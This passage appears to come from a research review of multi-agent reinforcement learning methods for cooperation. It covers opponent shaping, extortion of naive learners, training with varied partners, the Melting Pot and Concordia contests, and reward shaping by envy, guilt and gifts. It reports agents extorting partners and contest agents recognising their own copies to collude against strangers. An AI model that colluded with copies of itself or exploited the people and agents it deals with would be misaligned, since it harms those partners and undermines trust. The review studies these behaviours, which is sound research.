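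For example, if both agents in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate half the time, each averages 1.5. Cooperating then has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for its partner. Let β be 1 and γ be 0.9.

- After two rounds of mutual cooperation, each worth 0.5 above average, the sum is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.855. The adjusted advantage is −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.855 × 1 = +0.27, so the agent becomes more likely to cooperate.
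- After two rounds of mutual defection, each worth 0.5 below average, the sum is −0.855 and the adjusted advantage is −1.27. Cooperation becomes less likely than it would under naive learning.

Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA and LOQA contain products of advantages of the same general kind. They also proved that the extra term vanishes at any equilibrium, because every action the agents take there has an advantage of zero. This keeps agents at a good equilibrium once they reach it, but permanent defection is also an equilibrium, so the term does not move agents away from it.

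In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment produced something close to tit-for-tat across ten training runs. In the Coin Game, its agents cooperated with each other and with an agent that always cooperated, and an agent that always defected could not exploit them. Duque and colleagues also built a bargaining game in which two agents claim items that they value differently. Ordinary learners claimed everything. Learners trained on the sum of both rewards shared well with each other but did not retaliate when a selfish learner exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted an agent that always defected. Training in this game was unstable, and the results come from the best point in each run, not the end.

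Lee and colleagues later checked whether they could reproduce the original results of published shaping methods before admitting the methods to a tournament. Advantage Alignment and LOQA failed the check and did not take part. Their failure makes the original experiments less secure than the number of successful games suggests, but doesn't refute them, since a reimplementation can go wrong. Piche and colleagues have since applied Advantage Alignment to language models.

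### Why selfish shapers end up cooperating

A shaper benefits when its partner cooperates but has no direct incentive to cooperate itself. *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) explains the cooperation as the result of two opposing pressures. The paper uses the payoffs from the table at the start of this report, with 1 subtracted from each.

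The first pressure comes from naive partners, which a shaper learns to extort. An extortionist cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for its partner and keeps most of the gain. With a = 0.6 and b = 0 in the model above, the partner's slope is +0.2, so a naive learner ends up cooperating in every round. The learner earns 1.2 and the extortionist earns 2.4, both more than under mutual defection. This explains why Meulemans and colleagues found that shapers learned extortion even when they began as unconditional defectors.

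The second pressure appears when two extortionists meet. If both use a = 0.6 and b = 0, each cooperates less often than the other did in the previous round, so cooperation dies out and both earn 1. But because each one's reciprocity of 0.6 is above the threshold of one half, the other gains by cooperating more. When Meulemans and colleagues trained agents to extort naive learners and then paired them with each other, the extortion policies turned into cooperative ones.

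A population of naive learners and shapers creates both pressures. Across 32 training runs, shapers in such a population learned to cooperate with one another, even when they started out defecting unconditionally. Shapers trained only with other shapers kept defecting against one another. They never saw a partner learn during play, so they had no evidence that rewarding cooperation would produce more of it.

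The same account explains why the behavior of LOLA agents depends on how far they look ahead. A LOLA agent simulates its partner taking naive learning steps, starting from the partner's current policy. After a few steps, the simulated partner still resembles another shaper, so both pressures are present, but after many steps it becomes an ordinary naive learner and only the incentive to extort remains. Over 64 runs, Meulemans and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead and earned little when they looked far ahead. To check that the agents looking far ahead had learned extortion and not simple defection, they froze a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms.

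These experiments used exact gradients in a game with five parameters per agent. For neural networks, Meulemans and colleagues developed COALA-PG, which learns from the shaper's own history of play and needs no access to the partner's parameters or learning rule. A naive learner usually averages over a large batch of parallel games before it updates, so one action by the shaper in one game barely affects the update. But the updated policy then plays in all of those games, so COALA-PG's main innovation is to credit each action with later rewards across the whole batch.

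This correction made a large difference. In a mixed population playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, COALA-PG agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, without being told which kind they faced. When the same neural network was trained with the M-FOS rule instead, the whole population defected. M-FOS had reached cooperation in earlier work that used simple policies and exact rewards.

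Meulemans and colleagues also built CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a small grid, and trained five runs of each method. Two COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning more evenly and attacked each other less than agents trained with older methods. With a naive partner, a COALA-PG agent did less of the cleaning, but the partner still earned more than it did with agents trained by the other methods. The naive agents in this game did not start from scratch, because they would have learned too slowly.

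Weis and colleagues later asked whether varied partners are enough without any explicit shaping.

### Learning the learning rule

LOLA and Advantage Alignment use update rules designed by hand, whereas Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to produce the updates. In their method, DUOS, this network updates an ordinary policy that remembers the previous round. It does so after every 20-round match, using the agent's own experience. During training, the network learns which changes bring the most reward over a lifetime of 100 matches. It is then frozen, and in use it receives only the agent's own payoffs and both players' moves.

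The training partners were copies of the agent (40%), naive learners (40%), unconditional cooperators (10%) and unconditional defectors (10%). Lee and colleagues then added six rounds in which they trained new agents to exploit the rule and included these agents among the training partners.

Their prisoner's dilemma gives each agent 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When one agent exploits the other, the exploiter gets 5 and the other gets 0. By the end of 50 matches, a naive partner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. At those frequencies, DUOS would earn roughly 4.4 per round and its partner 0.6. Lee and colleagues then reran the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start. The naive partner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation depended on how DUOS changed its behaviour over time, not just on the final policy.

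With a copy of itself, DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over the whole lifetime and 99.8% at the end. Results were similar between copies from different training runs. DUOS was trained to maximize its own reward against other agents, but in matches between copies it was trained on the average of both agents' rewards, the shared-reward approach described earlier. The cooperation between copies therefore did not arise from pure self-interest.

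Lee and colleagues compared the methods in five games: the prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt, Chicken, the Coin Game and matching pennies, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. DUOS had the highest average score, 0.82 on a scale from 0 (the worst score in each game) to 1 (the best). SHAPER, a simplified relative of M-FOS, scored 0.71, M-FOS 0.61 and a naive learner 0.39. DUOS came first only in the prisoner's dilemma, where it earned the most overall despite losing six of its eight pairings. In Chicken, DUOS, SHAPER and M-FOS did not give way, so they mostly crashed.

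DUOS's failure in the Coin Game is more informative. The game has too many situations to adjust the policy for each one, so Lee and colleagues gave DUOS a simpler rule that multiplies an ordinary learning step by a number between −1 and 1. The rule can shrink or reverse the step but not enlarge it. DUOS learned a multiplier of about 1 everywhere, so it acted as an ordinary learner that does no shaping.

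### Reciprocity without a model of learning

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), the agent predicts how its partner will respond to an action but does not model how the partner learns. The agent never sees the partner's reward, so it estimates that reward by swapping roles in its own value function. This works only if the two agents have the same actions and face roughly the same kind of game.

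In the prisoner's dilemma used in these experiments, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Ignoring future rounds, an agent that gives equal weight to its own value and its estimate of the partner's will cooperate whatever it expects the partner to do. If it expects cooperation, cooperating scores 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting scores 4 + 0 = 4. If it expects defection, cooperating scores 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting scores 1 + 1 = 2. A selfish partner can therefore exploit it. Against PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, this version of the agent earned an average of 0.7, while PPO earned 3.7.

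Morri and colleagues therefore train a second, hostile policy that subtracts the partner's estimated value instead of adding it. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how much worse off its partner's moves have left it than cooperative moves would have. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then returns to cooperation. This is a learned version of the limited punishment analysed in the previous section.

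| Combined reward | Two PPO learners | PPO with switching agent | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10 and whoever names the lower number receives a bonus, so each has a reason to undercut the other. The switching agent in this table learned both policies while playing against PPO. When Morri and colleagues trained the policies beforehand and froze them, the result in the Traveler's Dilemma rose to 19.3.

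Punishment was less useful in CleanUp-Lite. Two PPO learners earned a combined 14, while a PPO learner and the switching agent earned 16, and a PPO learner and the version that always cooperates earned 18, although the ranges overlap. The switching agent made about 60,000 attempts to disable its partner during training, compared with 11,000 when two purely cooperative agents played each other. A disabled partner can't clean the river, so punishment also reduces the supply of apples.

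### More than two players

A single shaper has less influence in a group. Suppose each act of cooperation costs an agent 1 and gives 2 to every other member, and a lone shaper cooperates in proportion to the share of the other n − 1 members who cooperated. One member's cooperation then changes the shaper's response by r/(n − 1), so that member's slope is

2r/(n − 1) − 1.

With two players this is 2r − 1, and with three it is r − 1, which can't be positive. The shaper could instead cooperate only if everyone else did. This gives each member a strong incentive to cooperate as long as all the others do, but one defector removes it.

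*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi et al., 2023) extended SHAPER to groups of three to five players in four games and found that its advantage over naive learning shrank as groups grew. SHAPER's results were weakest in games where a majority had to cooperate before anyone benefited. Group size alone doesn't determine the difficulty, because one of these games required three cooperators with either four or five players, and random play reaches that number 31% of the time with four players and 50% with five.

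Adding shapers did not reliably help either. In the group version of the prisoner's dilemma, the total reward was highest when about a third of the agents were shapers. It fell when shapers were the majority, because they exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. But in Snowdrift, where one agent clearing the road is enough for everybody, more shapers raised the total by settling which naive learner would clear it.

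Duque and colleagues report a better result with seven agents in Commons Harvest, a game similar to Harvest. Five copies of the trained agent shared the apples with two greedy agents. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a strong selfish agent scores about 1, the best of ten Advantage Alignment runs scored 1.63 and the best alternative scored 0.94. In that Advantage Alignment run, each agent guarded one patch and drove others away. A higher shaping weight produced agents that rotated between patches and left enough apples to regrow. The group earned more when every member behaved this way, but greedy agents exploited the strategy.

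In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) later applied Advantage Alignment to five companies and three investors in a simulated economy exposed to climate damage. They found that the simulation was not a social dilemma at its original settings, since even investors rewarded almost entirely for environmental performance produced much the same outcome. They created a dilemma by making spending on climate protection 70 times as effective. Advantage Alignment then produced more total wealth than standard learners, including those with environmental incentives. This is evidence that the method can run with eight agents of two kinds, but it is weak evidence about climate investment because the settings were changed.

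### Shaping as a method of exploitation

The same training that teaches a partner to cooperate can teach it to accept a bad deal. Meulemans and colleagues found that shapers extorted naive learners, and Souly and colleagues found that shapers heavily exploited other players in the prisoner's dilemma and Snowdrift. A designer who adds a shaper to a population of simpler agents may raise the total reward but shift much of it to the shaper's owner.

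An extorted partner may still gain. A naive learner earned 1.46 with a LOLA agent, compared with 1.01 with another naive learner. It could earn 1.96 by adopting LOLA, so being exploited also gives it a reason to switch, after which both agents cooperate. Souly and colleagues report that shapers accepted lower rewards when they could not exploit anyone and the alternative was a collapse.

The DUOS result is harder to defend because its naive partner earned about 0.6, less than the 1 it would have received from mutual defection. A learner that finds its best reply to a fixed policy earns at least 1 per round, since constant defection guarantees that much. DUOS kept its partner below this level by changing its policy faster than the partner could adjust. Comparing a partner's total reward with what it would have earned without the shaper is therefore a better test of exploitation than checking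 whether it cooperates.

Whether upgrading is a realistic defence depends on the partner. Two laboratories could both adopt a shaping method, but a simple program or a person may have no equivalent option.

### From small games to larger ones

Small games make the cause of cooperation unusually easy to identify. Researchers can calculate a partner's gradient, freeze one agent and train another against it, as Meulemans and colleagues did. But these games also leave out several difficulties of more complex settings.

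In a matrix game, a partner's defection is visible and its cause is obvious. With several partners, or with actions whose effects appear much later, an agent must work out whom to punish and for what. DUOS stopped shaping its partner when it moved from a game with five remembered situations to the Coin Game. Morri and colleagues restrict their method to two players because only one partner could then be responsible for a defection.

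These experiments also give the shaper far more practice than most real interactions would. For SHAPER, Souly and colleagues used trials of 1,000 episodes with 100 rounds each, so the shaper played 100,000 rounds with its learning partners before first updating its own policy. The partners used a known type of learning rule and kept updating throughout. A partner that updates rarely, or uses a different rule, gives a shaper much less opportunity to influence its learning.

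Finally, the agents cannot change partners. The extorted learner in the example above accepts 1.2 per round because its only alternative is mutual defection. If it could switch to a reciprocating partner and earn 2, the extortionist would have to offer better terms or lose its partner.

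## Experiments with varied training partners and tests against strangers

Opponent shaping changes an agent's learning rule. A simpler approach keeps an ordinary learning rule and varies the partners the agent trains with. Researchers then test the trained agent with partners it did not meet in training.

### What agents miss when they train with copies of themselves

In self-play, an agent practises against copies of itself. In a social dilemma, this usually ends in mutual defection, after which the agent never meets a partner that would repay cooperation. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, notes that a learner would come to follow its partner's lead if half of its partners played tit-for-tat and half always defected. Self-play can't provide that mixture once all the copies defect.

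Self-play that reaches cooperation can still fail to teach agents how to respond to defection. Two copies of grim trigger earn 2 each in every round, and so do two unconditional cooperators. These policies differ only in how they respond to defection, which never happens in these pairings, so the training reward doesn't favor either one. Against a partner that always defects, grim trigger earns 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, while the unconditional cooperator earns 0 in every round.

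Agents can also forget what they have learned. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry whose designers rewarded agents for planting red berries and for attacking anyone who planted another colour. The agents trained by self-play, with copies of themselves as partners. After some training all the copies planted red, so the agents had nobody left to attack and stopped valuing attacks. The designers concluded that self-play was not enough and added partners that moved at random.

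A common remedy is to store earlier versions of the agent and reuse them as partners. In Baker's experiments, each agent had a 10% chance of being a randomly chosen earlier version. This made reciprocity much more stable, and researchers now use a similar store when training language models. But all the stored versions come from a single training run, so they contain only behaviour that has already appeared in that run.

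Another remedy is to train a population whose members have different goals. One of the top six teams in the contest that Trivedi and colleagues describe gave its agents "personas". In each episode, an agent was rewarded either for raising the group's average reward or for lowering it.

### Randomised preferences

Baker, working at OpenAI, created variety by changing the agents' rewards at random. At the start of each episode, the program splits the agents into groups whose members share rewards in random proportions. Agent i receives

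Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ rⱼ,

where rⱼ is what agent j earned and the shares Tᵢⱼ add up to 1. Each agent sees only a noisy reading of these shares, and the amount of noise differs between agents. An agent is therefore often unsure whether its partner is a friend or a rival and has to judge by the partner's behaviour.

Baker's prisoner's dilemma is the one used here with every payoff doubled and then reduced by 2. The earlier result for reward sharing therefore applies, and cooperation is dominant for an agent that keeps less than two thirds of its own reward. With two agents, half of the episodes involve no sharing. In the other half, an agent keeps less than two thirds of its reward three times out of four. Cooperation is therefore dominant for a given partner in three episodes out of eight, and in the other five the partner has the usual temptation to defect. Training produces both kinds of partner without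 anyone programming them.

Baker removed the sharing and the noise for the tests, which left the ordinary selfish game. The agents cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Agents trained purely selfishly ended up defecting against each other.

The two agents learned to defect when they received the same noisy reading, and to cooperate when their readings differed but were equally noisy. In the second case, however, they often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. The agents also failed to learn reciprocity when group members shared rewards equally and there was no noise.

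In a version where three agents took turns, they learned, though imperfectly, to treat a stranger according to how it had treated others. In Cleanup and Harvest, Baker's method achieved about the same collective return as earlier methods. Noise made no difference there, so random sharing was sufficient. Collective return alone doesn't show whether the agents had learned to reciprocate.

It also matters who benefits. In a survival game called Oasis, three agents compete for food that can support only two. Agents trained with Baker's method earned more on average and died less often than selfish learners, but a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. The other two had learned to form a coalition against it. Learning was also slow, with 1,000 training steps taking about 3.8 million episodes.

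### Fixed strategies and hidden identities

Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation without sharing rewards. Their agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with each payoff 1 lower than in this report. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, all drawn at random between 0 and 1. Agents were not told what they were facing, so they had to work it out from the moves and rewards so far.

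Weis and colleagues tried both A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a method called predictive policy improvement. The second method trains a network to predict how a game will unfold, simulates 15 rounds ahead for each possible move, and favours the move that leads to more reward. Learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both methods, in results averaged over ten runs.

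Agents can't have learned this directly from the fixed strategies, because few of those strategies reward cooperation. In a long game, only about 7% of strategies drawn in this way respond strongly enough to pass the reciprocity threshold of one half. But the fixed partners do give an agent a reason to test each partner before deciding how to treat it.

Weis and colleagues removed parts of this design in two further experiments. In one, learners met only other learners. In the other, the fixed strategies remained, but the agent was told its partner's identity at the start of each game. It received the five probabilities if the partner was a fixed strategy, or a marker if the partner was another learner. Both experiments ended in mutual defection.

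The second result is more surprising, because those agents met exactly the same variety of partners. A likely explanation is that the labels let an agent treat the two kinds of game separately. It can look up the best reply to a fixed strategy, and with other learners it faces the same problem as in self-play. Without labels, an agent that tests and adapts to fixed strategies also tests and adapts to other learners.

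Weis and colleagues then tested the mechanism one step at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to adapt during a game, moving towards the best reply to whichever strategy it faced.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt.
3. They trained two of these extortionists against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and training then strengthened the change.

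This is the extortion account of Meulemans and colleagues, with adaptation inside a single game taking the place of learning between games.

The third step was less reliable with A2C. Over five runs, pairs of A2C extortionists first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Agents trained with the two methods also learned different kinds of exploitation in the second step. On the payoff scale used here, the A2C extortionist earned about 2.25 per round, more than mutual cooperation yields, while the extortionist trained with the other method earned about 1.9.

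All of this evidence comes from one two-player game and from small networks with 128 memory units. The length of the game may also matter, because agents that can count the rounds would defect throughout, according to the earlier argument about known endings. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for networks this small to behave as if the game had no end. A larger network might learn to count, but ending each game at random would remove the problem.

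They suggest that the approach could scale to large language models, which already train on varied data and adapt to their input, but did not test any. Real agents also often know something about their partners, and the reputation systems discussed earlier depend on that knowledge. The labels in this experiment revealed a fixed partner's entire strategy, so it is unclear whether a name or a partial record would also undermine cooperation.

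### How Melting Pot tests agents with strangers

Weis and colleagues' main result concerns agents that trained in the same pool. Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds from Google DeepMind, tests how agents behave with partners from outside their training pool. The first version, presented in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), had about 85 test scenarios, and there are now more than 250. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) warns that without such tests, researchers can mistake agents increasingly overfitting to one another for progress.

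Researchers may train their agents in a Melting Pot world for as long as they like. The test then mixes these agents with unfamiliar bots in the same world, so any new difficulty comes from the partners. The score is the average reward of the agents under test, not the bots.

In "resident" scenarios, the tested agents are the majority and have to keep cooperating when a few strangers arrive. In "visitor" scenarios, they are the minority and have to adapt to the bots' habits. Doing well in both is harder than doing well in one. For example, an agent that only picks apples in Cleanup can do well as a lone visitor among bots that clean the river, but a group of only such agents would have no apples.

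To build the bots, the designers train a network to carry out simple goals, such as cleaning, and then write a short script that switches between those goals. One bot in Cleanup cleans only when others are cleaning. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, some bots cooperate until a partner has defected against them once, twice or three times, and then defect in all later encounters.

### The Melting Pot contest

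In 2023, a contest invited teams to build agents for four of these worlds, including Cleanup and an eight-player prisoner's dilemma. Trivedi and colleagues report that it attracted more than 600 participants. In the first phase, 73 teams submitted agents and received scores on 22 public scenarios. In the final phase, 23 teams competed on 51 scenarios whose bots they could not inspect. Eight teams beat the best earlier result in each phase. These figures don't show how far scores fell on unseen scenarios, because most teams dropped out between the phases.

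The winning entry followed hand-written rules, with a separate set for each world, and involved no learning. In Territory, where agents claim walls and can attack one another, the winning agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and beams. They treated any neighbour that didn't perform the same sequence as a stranger and attacked it when they could. In one recorded game, two tested agents eliminated the only bot and then shared its territory.

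Two other high-ranking teams also used recognition routines. In Cleanup, some agents lined up at an agreed place to identify one another. They cleaned just enough to prompt the reciprocating bots to start, then switched to eating apples.

These agents passed a test with unfamiliar partners by treating them worse than familiar ones. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the bots with low rewards, and that the top two teams did very well in some worlds and badly in others. The scoring rule allowed both because it ignored the bots' rewards and averaged scores across worlds. Trivedi and colleagues recommend ranking teams separately in each world, using more varied scenarios and measuring how the tested agents affect everyone else.

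In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later used a statistical model to infer which social abilities each entry had. The top-ranked entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that didn't require those abilities, and some lower-ranked entries were better at cooperating. A high score with held-out partners is therefore weak evidence of robust cooperation unless the partners benefit too.

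Teams were also partly prepared for the final test. They had ten days before it to adjust their agents using scores from 12 of the 51 hidden scenarios. The hidden scenarios were variations on the public ones, and Trivedi and colleagues concluded that the two sets were more alike than they had expected.

### The Concordia contest for language-model agents

Many of the same organisers ran a successor in 2024 with agents that communicate in ordinary language. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Each team wrote the code around it that stored memories, framed questions for the model and chose among its answers.

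The contest had five settings. Workers decided whether to join a strike, villages negotiated a defensive alliance, merchants haggled over fruit, friends chose a pub, and contestants on a reality show played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. A separate language model acted as game master, describing events and deciding the outcome of each agent's actions. As in Melting Pot, the tested agents were sometimes the majority and sometimes the minority.

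On 14 held-out scenarios, the average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five entries did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher during development, which Smith and colleagues say may indicate overfitting to the public scenarios. They don't report how large the drop was on average.

Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best entries differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, while the weakest entries were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. However, these abilities are hard to separate from the settings. For example, only the pub setting was labelled "coordination" and only the reality show was labelled "convention following", so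 a low score could also reflect some other difficulty of that setting.

Participants often saw an agent say one thing and then do another. Smith and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the underlying model, which was small even by 2024 standards. The results are therefore better evidence of how well such code carries over to new scenarios than of what current language models can do.

In the final round, the five best agents and the baseline played one another instead of the organisers' characters, and the order changed considerably. The entry that had ranked first on the held-out scenarios came last of the six on Elo, a rating based on wins and losses, although three other ranking methods put it fourth. The winner had ranked fourth on the held-out scenarios. Its designer had told it to look for common ground with the other agents while still considering its own expected profit.

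At least two teams again built agents to recognise others like themselves. One agent was designed to detect its own copies, and the other looked for potential colluders and changed strategy when it found them. They finished 20th and 23rd of 26 on Elo, counting the baseline. Recognition seems to have been less useful here than in Melting Pot, but two entries that differed from the others in many ways are not enough to show why.

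### What a varied pool has to contain

An agent does not learn to cooperate from partners that differ only in how often they cooperate, because always defecting is the best reply to any partner that never responds to its behaviour. A useful pool needs both partners that respond and partners that don't, so that the agent has to find out which kind it is facing.

We can calculate how many responsive partners are enough in a simple case. Suppose a fraction w of the pool plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, and each game lasts N rounds. With a tit-for-tat partner, an agent earns 2N by playing tit-for-tat itself and N + 2 by always defecting. With a defector, tit-for-tat earns 1 less than always defecting. Tit-for-tat is therefore the better policy overall if

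w > 1/(N − 1).

For testing a partner to be worthwhile, the pool must contain more than 11% reciprocators in a ten-round game, but just over 1% is enough in a 100-round game. Agents trained on long games may therefore have learned to test partners in a way that isn't worthwhile in short ones. The calculation shows only which policy earns more, and a learner may still fail to find that policy if it rarely meets the partners that make it worthwhile.

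Random sampling covers a space of strategies only when that space is small. In the pool used by Weis and colleagues, a random partner comes within 0.1 of tit-for-tat on all five probabilities about once in 100,000 draws. Strategies that remember two rounds need 21 probabilities, and a random draw comes that close to a given deterministic strategy about once in 10²¹. A network doesn't need to train against every strategy, since it can generalise from similar ones, but the number of possible strategies grows so quickly that designers of larger pools have to choose which partners to include.

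Adding chosen partners does not always help. The contest team that used personas also trained with bots from the public scenarios, but this slowed training and did not improve results much. The team then tried a different scenario in each episode, but rewards varied so much between scenarios that training became unstable.

### What tests with strangers can establish

If researchers draw test partners at random from a known population, they can put an upper limit on how often an agent would fail across that population. If the agent copes with all k partners it meets, we can be 95% confident that it would fail with less than a fraction 1 − 0.05^(1/k) of the population. This limit is about 6% for 51 partners and about 19% for 14. These are best cases for tests the size of the two contests, because the organisers designed their scenarios instead of drawing them at random, and many of the scenarios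 were similar.

No such number covers partners from outside the population, and no agent can cooperate with every conceivable partner. One partner might cooperate forever if the agent's first move is to cooperate and otherwise always defect, while another might do the reverse. Whichever move the agent makes first, one of the two will always defect against it. Claims of robust cooperation therefore depend on an assumption about which partners are likely.

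Protection from exploitation, by contrast, can cover every partner in a simple game. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, an agent can track how far its total has fallen below 1 per round, the payoff that defection guarantees, and defect permanently once the shortfall reaches a fixed limit. No partner can push its losses past that limit. A world like Cleanup, where partners can attack and apples depend on other agents' work, has no equally simple fallback.

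Designers can also look for partners they did not think of. Piche and colleagues train a new selfish learner against the frozen agent, which searches for weaknesses automatically, although a failed search doesn't prove that there are none. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* proposes adding newer agents to the test population as they appear, and the final round of the Concordia contest did something similar with rival entries. A 2026 contest announced in *GLEE Competition at IAB@NeurIPS 2026* adds human players, who compete live with the submitted agents in games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion.

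## Simulated worlds in which agents' own rewards are changed or agents pay one another

A designer can build concern for others into each agent's reward, or let the agents reward one another. Both methods change the payoffs of the game, unlike opponent shaping and training with varied partners. Researchers have tested these two methods mainly in grid worlds such as Cleanup, Harvest and the Coin Game.

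### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues gave their agents an aversion to unequal rewards. They took the formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, who proposed it in 1999 as a model of how people behave in laboratory games. In a group of n agents, agent i learns from

rᵢ − α/(n − 1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where rⱼ is what agent j earned. The first sum penalises an agent for earning less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy. The second penalises it for earning more, which they compare to guilt.

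In the prisoner's dilemma, the two agents earn different amounts only when one defects alone, and the difference is then 3. The defector's reward falls from 3 to 3 − 3β, and the exploited cooperator's falls from 0 to −3α. If the partner cooperates with probability q, the slope in p becomes

(3β − 1)q − (1 + 3α)(1 − q).

Guilt removes greed once β exceeds 1/3, but it doesn't reduce fear, and envy increases fear. With β at 0.5 and no envy, the slope is positive only if q, the probability that the partner cooperates, is above 2/3. Guilty agents therefore cooperate with partners that mostly cooperate and defect against the rest.

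*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) finds a similar split among agents that put some weight on a partner's payoff but can't observe how much weight the partner puts on their own. When fear outweighs greed, universal cooperation and universal defection can both be equilibria, even if every agent has correct beliefs about how altruistic partners tend to be. An agent that doubts those beliefs enough will also stop cooperating.

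A selfish partner can exploit the threshold. If it defects in 30% of rounds, a guilty agent with β at 0.5 still does best by always cooperating. The guilty agent then earns 1.4 per round and its partner earns 2.3. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are exploitable, since cooperation needed a group consisting mostly of them.

Agents in a grid world rarely collect rewards at the same moment, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals that fade over time. Each agent's total is multiplied by γλ at every step before its new reward is added, and every agent can see everyone's total. An agent that gets ahead is penalized at each step until its lead fades, so even a small β can matter. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.95, values from a later experiment, a lead of one apple leads to a total penalty of about 17β. If β is 0.05, the guilt penalty cancels out 0.84 of the apple's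 reward of 1.

In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents earned a high collective return, with two agents consistently cleaning the river. An agent can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning, because this produces apples for the others. Envy didn't help, because fining a free-rider does not make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, envy was much more effective than guilt. One envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined the agents that took too many. Guilt helped only a little, probably because an agent's lead depends on which apples happen to be nearby and so doesn't reliably show overharvesting. But each fine removes 51 from the group's total reward, the value of 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues report very large losses to fines. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) makes the general point that punishment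 leaves both sides with less and directly benefits neither, while a reward adds value if the receiver gains more than the giver loses.

Both the envy and guilt penalties also help agents learn about delayed harm, because inequality appears immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

The formula can also penalise the wrong agent when agents have unequal opportunities. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom must serve five extra years for an earlier conviction. If that prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector serves five years and the cooperator three. The cooperator is better off, so the formula assigns guilt to the cooperator and envy to the defector. Demir and colleagues instead rescale each agent's rewards to its own observed range before comparing them. In grid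 worlds with unequal agents, this led to cooperation sooner. They also found that agents could do about as well with local feedback as when they saw everyone's rewards.

### Gifts between agents

Agents can also change one another's rewards directly. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten agents in Harvest an extra action that sends a reward of 1, split among the agents within range. They compared three rules for who pays:

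- Under zero-sum gifting, the giver loses what it gives.
- Under a fixed budget, each agent can give away 40 per episode at no cost to itself.
- Under a replenishable budget, an agent gets one free gift for every two apples it collects.

Without gifts, the agents went through a long collapse between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500, when they depleted the apples too quickly. Free gifts did not change this. Agents with zero-sum gifts had only a brief dip and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes sooner.

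Agents can also exploit free gifts. Two agents with fixed budgets could stand together and earn 40 each from gifts without collecting any apples. Under zero-sum gifting, the same exchange would earn them nothing.

It is less clear why the zero-sum gifts helped. The agents could not tell one another apart, so they couldn't return a favour to a particular giver. They also began shooting one another much earlier than the other groups did, which temporarily removed rivals and left fewer agents collecting apples. All the groups eventually had the same average number of active agents, so gifting may have hastened an outcome the agents would have reached anyway. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) describes a more selective gifting scheme, in which an agent sets each partner's share according to its inferred relationship with that partner.

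### Learning what to pay for

Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to training agents to give gifts. It credits an action with rewards from the same episode, but a gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after many learning updates, usually in later episodes. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with LIO, a form of opponent shaping that works through payments.

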